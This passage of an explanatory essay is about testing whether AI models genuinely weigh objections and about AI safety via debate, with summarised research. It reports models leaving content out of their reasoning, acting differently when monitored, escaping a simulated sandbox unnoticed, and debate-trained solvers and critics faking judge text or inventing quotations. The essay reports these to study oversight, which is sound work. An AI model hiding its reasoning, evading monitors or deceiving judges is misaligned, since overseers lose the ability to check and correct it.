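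4. **Ask critical questions.** In a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answers don't affect the other steps, the tester asks whether the two groups of junctions had similar traffic and whether the effects of the two measures simply add up. The answers show how well the model can support its new estimate. They can't show that this support played any part in producing it.

5. **Compare the internal evidence.** If the tester has access to the model's activations, a probe may indicate when it settled on 10 points. A forced answer can give similar evidence without activations, if the tester can cut the transcript short. Neither can show whether an early answer took account of the objection, so the tester needs the results of the substitution to settle that.

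A single total score would hide where the results disagree, which is the most useful information. If the estimate closely follows the user's figure, but the transcript attributes the estimate to a design manual and never mentions the user's junctions, the reply is responsive and the transcript is unfaithful. The developer then has a problem with monitoring rather than with how the model treats objections. If the model concedes the point in words but its estimate stays at 30 whatever figure the user gives, it is simulating engagement, however well it answers the critical questions.

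The procedure suits claims that a tester can vary and measure. It is harder to apply to an ethical objection to a proposal, because people may disagree about which changes should matter.

### How many accusations would be right

Running all five steps on every conversation would be slow and expensive. A developer might instead have a monitor read all the transcripts and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose 10% of 1,000 transcripts contain simulated engagement, and the monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

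| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engagement | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine inquiry | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flags are right, or about 37%. The monitor is much more likely to flag a simulated transcript than a genuine one, but there are nine times as many genuine ones for it to be wrong about. In general,

P(simulated | flagged) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f),

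where *p* is the share of transcripts that are simulated, *t* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of genuine transcripts that it wrongly flags. With the same monitor, 84% of flags would be right if half of all transcripts were simulated, but only 5% if one in a hundred were.

Checking the flagged transcripts a second time would help. Suppose the developer runs the substitution test on all 215, with the same error rates as the monitor. It would confirm 64 of the 80 correct flags and about 20 of the 135 false ones, so about 76% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the developer would now catch 64 of the 100 simulated transcripts instead of 80. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If both tend to misclassify the same replies, such as brief but justified refusals to change an answer, the second test will remove fewer false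 flags.

The share of flagged transcripts is also a poor estimate of how common simulated engagement is. The monitor flagged 21.5% of them, more than twice the true share. A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can correct for this:

p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f) = (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.10.

The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates, though. If the developer believed that the monitor wrongly flagged 20% of genuine transcripts instead of 15%, the formula would give 2.5% instead of 10%. To measure the error rates, the developer needs transcripts that it already knows to be genuine or not. It could get some by instructing a model to ignore objections, but these deliberate failures may be easier to spot than natural ones.

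### What testers can see

Much of the procedure works without a reasoning transcript. Anyone who can rerun a conversation can list the commitments in the replies, substitute objections, add filler and ask critical questions. Probes require the model's activations, so with a closed model, only the developer and outsiders given access by the developer can use them.

The transcript matters for deciding whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but outsiders may not be able to read it. Some companies encrypt the reasoning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4's in the moral test. Others provide only a summary, typically written by a cheaper, less capable model, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). A summary may omit an objection that the model discussed at length. A tester who has only the summary can judge whether the reply responds to the objection, but not whether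 the transcript is faithful.

Complete transcripts may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents the findings of Taylor and colleagues, who write that some of the properties behind monitorability are weakening faster than they expected. As 凤凰网 reports, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use. A model with this ability could omit any acknowledgement of the objection that changed its answer. Reading the transcript wouldn't reveal the omission, but a substitution test would still detect the objection's effect.

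In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so these escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. Because the monitor never saw the models' reasoning, the result doesn't count against reading transcripts, and if anything supports keeping them readable.

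Training seems to be one cause of the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Rewarding any of the markers in training may teach a model to imitate them without the responsiveness they are meant to indicate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which trains models to reason more faithfully, warns that these models may learn kinds of obfuscation that its tests don't cover.

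Substitution has its own weakness, because a model that recognised a series of altered objections as a test might weigh them more carefully than it would a real user's. According to 凤凰网, the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. Testers should therefore take their objections from real conversations where they can, and change as little as possible.

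## Debate before a judge

Testers can rerun a conversation repeatedly, but someone deciding which of two AI systems is right may see only one exchange. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such exchanges to train systems on questions too hard for people to answer or check. In a zero-sum debate, two copies of a model each give an answer and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. After training, users need only the answer, because a model trained against a good critic should have learned to give answers that survive criticism.

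The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues don't assume this is always true, and say only experiments can settle it for a given setting.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

One of their examples, shown here in a small version, involves counting prime numbers. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Bob asks her to divide up the total, and she says three are in the range 1 to 5 and two in the range 6 to 10. Bob challenges the second range. Alice now claims one prime from 6 to 7 and one from 8 to 10. Bob challenges the last claim, Alice names 9, and the judge rules against her because 9 is 3 × 3. A dispute about the primes up to a million would take about 20 halvings, and the judge would still check only one number.

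In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question, x is her statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. In words, she has a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect players could lead a fast but limited judge to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one answer and its supporting evidence can handle the class NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

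This argument depends on Alice having to answer Bob's challenges, since a refutation helps the judge only if the other side is penalized for ignoring it. If she could respond to each challenge by explaining how useful primes are in cryptography, without penalty, the judge would have to count the primes without help.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, debate with six pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The liar did much better when it could change its answer during the game.

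### Debaters who avoided being pinned down

In late 2019, an OpenAI team that included Irving and Christiano tried debates between people. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles and included what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

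Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or called them too vague and asked new ones. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. The debaters often just repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive points.

The team then limited each round to one claim and one objection to it. Dishonest debaters turned to ambiguity instead. In the dispute about primes, Alice could say that there are three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob challenges the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true on some reading of "between", but she has counted 5 twice.

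The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what has happened since. He asks several copies whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If they all say no, her second count is wrong. If they all say yes, her ranges overlap. If they disagree, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. Alice can also refuse to say whether a claim is true, but then she can't use that claim in her own argument. This rules out the empty hedging that Walton and Krabbe worried about. The team found cross-examination promising in several practice debates but didn't measure its effect on judges' accuracy.

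Very long arguments remained a problem. Bob may know that an argument contains an error without knowing where it is. If he has to guess which half to challenge each time, his chance of reaching a single error after 20 halvings is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. He would almost certainly lose, even if he had answered every claim honestly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules for such arguments.

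### When debaters can't change sides

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many later experiments assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Like the lawyer defending the polluting company, a debater that sticks to its assigned answer is not showing bad faith.

Even debaters who choose their own sides can't freely change their minds. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then says "Wait, no…Hawaii!", she loses, because she has given up on Alaska without finding anything wrong with Bali. Two friends planning a trip would welcome the new idea. In a debate, the judge should be the one open to changing position, so testers should look for responsiveness to reasons in the judge.

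Other markers still apply to the debaters. Suppose a model has to defend the claim that the roundabout alone cut crashes by 30%, and its opponent points out that crashes also fell at junctions with only a speed cut. The model can't lower the figure, but it can argue that those junctions were unusually dangerous to begin with and so had more room to improve. That reply responds to the opponent's specific objection. Whichever side the model is on, it counts against the model if it gives a reply that would fit any objection, misquotes something, or denies what it wrote one turn earlier.

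### Human judges and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct judges who start out wrong. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three turns of up to 100 words each. Both wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other until the second turn. Each debater had to keep to a consistent general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted into agreement.

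The human experiments involved 507 people without expertise in the topics. In the main experiment, each person picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate about it and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In a control condition, a single adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, and the judge could question the adviser. Accuracy did not really change in that condition (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

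These numbers are weaker evidence for debate than they appear. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the adviser group, and the final gap of about 9 points between them could be due to chance.

Model judges showed no consistent benefit. The table covers five commercial models that the researchers had not given any prior belief.

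| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did.

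In another condition, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general view of each topic. Judges with the true view went from 91.4% to 93.4% after debate, while those with the false view went from 13.1% to 8.1%. On average, the same debates moved each group further towards its assigned view. Some of this may be obedience, since the researchers told the model to answer from that perspective, though they also told it to revise the view if the debate gave strong reasons. But if a judge uses a debate mainly to support what it already thinks, how well the debaters answer each other makes little difference.

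### Whether the judge needs to see a reply

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) directly tested whether rebuttals help. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then argued for or against the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five debater-judge pairings, debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than a control in which the solver argued alone. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and also found no benefit from rebuttals.

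These results may be weaker evidence than they seem against the argument that debaters have to answer each other, because the critic's opening statement already responds to a particular solution. If the critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can try that input without another reply from the solver.

Whether debate helped depended on whether the judge checked the solution. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were a witness's testimony. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so they could give the judges little help.

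### What critics learn in training

Elasky and colleagues used models that hadn't been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind carried out the training that the original proposal called for, but with an AI judge instead of a human. They trained one model both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that didn't, so if six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

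In a control without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained passages falsely presented as the writing of the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the control, and stayed much closer to its peak afterward. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the control and that result.

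One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only real flaws. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack, because every vote for a correct solution reduced its reward.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Giving the solver a turn to reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, although the solver's replies became full of capital letters and accusations. In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, the extra turn had not helped. Replies therefore seem to matter most when judges can't check a claim for themselves, which is the situation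 debate is meant for.

In a separate team's experiment with smaller models, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms. When debates had more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

A judge using the markers would catch each of these tricks. Checking quotations against the solver's own words would expose the invented ones. A list of the critic's commitments would show the last-minute reversal, since the critic withdrew its agreement without giving a reason. The blanket condemnation shows no uptake of the solver's work, because it would fit any solution.

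Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, use a formula that shows why a blanket condemnation is worthless to a judge. Applied to a critic, the evidence in a message *m* is

l(m) = log [P(m | solution wrong) / P(m | solution right)].

Suppose a critic calls 90% of wrong solutions "incomplete", and 90% of right ones too. The judge learns nothing from this criticism because it is equally likely whether the solution is right or wrong. If the critic instead identifies a specific line as faulty in 60% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones, that criticism is 12 times as likely when the solution is wrong. A judge who began with even odds should then think the solution 12 times as likely to be wrong as right.

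Chen and colleagues also prove that wanting to win doesn't guarantee that debaters will send informative messages. If the judge expects noise and ignores the messages, neither debater gains by sending anything better, so the debate can stay uninformative indefinitely.

### Mistakes that judges share

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, will reach the right majority verdict 71% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and debaters can learn to exploit those mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and co-authors, who show that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest diverse juries as a partial remedy.

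When Carro and colleagues combined human jurors' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Letting the jurors discuss the debate afterwards brought no further gain. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had a variety of invented personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

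A jury can't correct a bias that all its members share, such as model judges' tendency to favor confident prose. Even a large jury might side with a confident liar against an honest debater who admits some doubt.

### Giving judges the markers

Judges could receive a list of the points each side has left unanswered. The OpenAI team's structured debates came close to this, because the record showed whether a debater had conceded or contested each objection. But the team didn't compare judges who had this record with judges who had only a plain transcript, so the idea remains untested. The team was also unsure what judges should infer from an objection. A debater who is about to lose has reason to raise any objection that improves their chances, whether or not it is sound.

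A program could check whether debaters represent each other accurately. Chen and colleagues tested a similar check, in which a program confirmed that quotations matched the original word for word. They combined it with instructions telling debaters to supply missing evidence, accept the other side's correct points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence. The debaters had to find mistakes in answers written by other models. Averaged over six pairs of models, this combination was the only debate format that beat the better member of the pair working alone. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below that member for four of the pairs.

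That comparison doesn't show how much the quotation check contributed. Exact matching would expose the quotations that Kenton and colleagues' critic made up, but it can't detect an unfair paraphrase or a quotation taken out of context. In those cases, the judge could ask the other debater whether the paraphrase or quotation is fair, though a dishonest debater might reject a fair one.

Several experiments have let debaters concede. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a solution from the start. The debates often helped, but the researchers didn't compare this critic with one that had to object. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that permission to concede makes little difference if conceding lowers the reward. In preliminary runs, allowing draws did no better than having no critic.

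They also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so that it gained by conceding when a solution was right. The critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. This reward also requires known answers, but debate is meant to supervise models on questions nobody can yet answer.

### Truth, manners and distractions

Someone might object that judges should decide which answer is true, not which debater behaved better. An honest debater with only 100 words may have to ignore nine foolish points to address the one that matters, while a dishonest one might answer all ten courteously and still be wrong.

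Irving and colleagues' rules partly reflect this concern. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Under the proposed rules, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent has made several other arguments. A judge who just counted unanswered points would restore that penalty and reward whoever raised the most objections.

Judges can avoid this by asking what would follow if an unanswered point were correct. The debater defending the roundabout can ignore a remark about newly painted buses without weakening its case, but ignoring the lower speed limit leaves its 30% figure unsupported. The judge still has to find out whether the speed limit changed. Elasky and colleagues' less successful judges took the critic's word instead of checking, and a judge who treats a list of unanswered points as a verdict would repeat their mistake.

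Debate rules can also make distractions less rewarding. When a round covers only one objection, as in the OpenAI team's format, raising nine others doesn't use up the honest debater's words. The team made the test deliberately hard by letting the dishonest debater choose which disagreement to pursue, so honest debaters had to be able to win on any of them.
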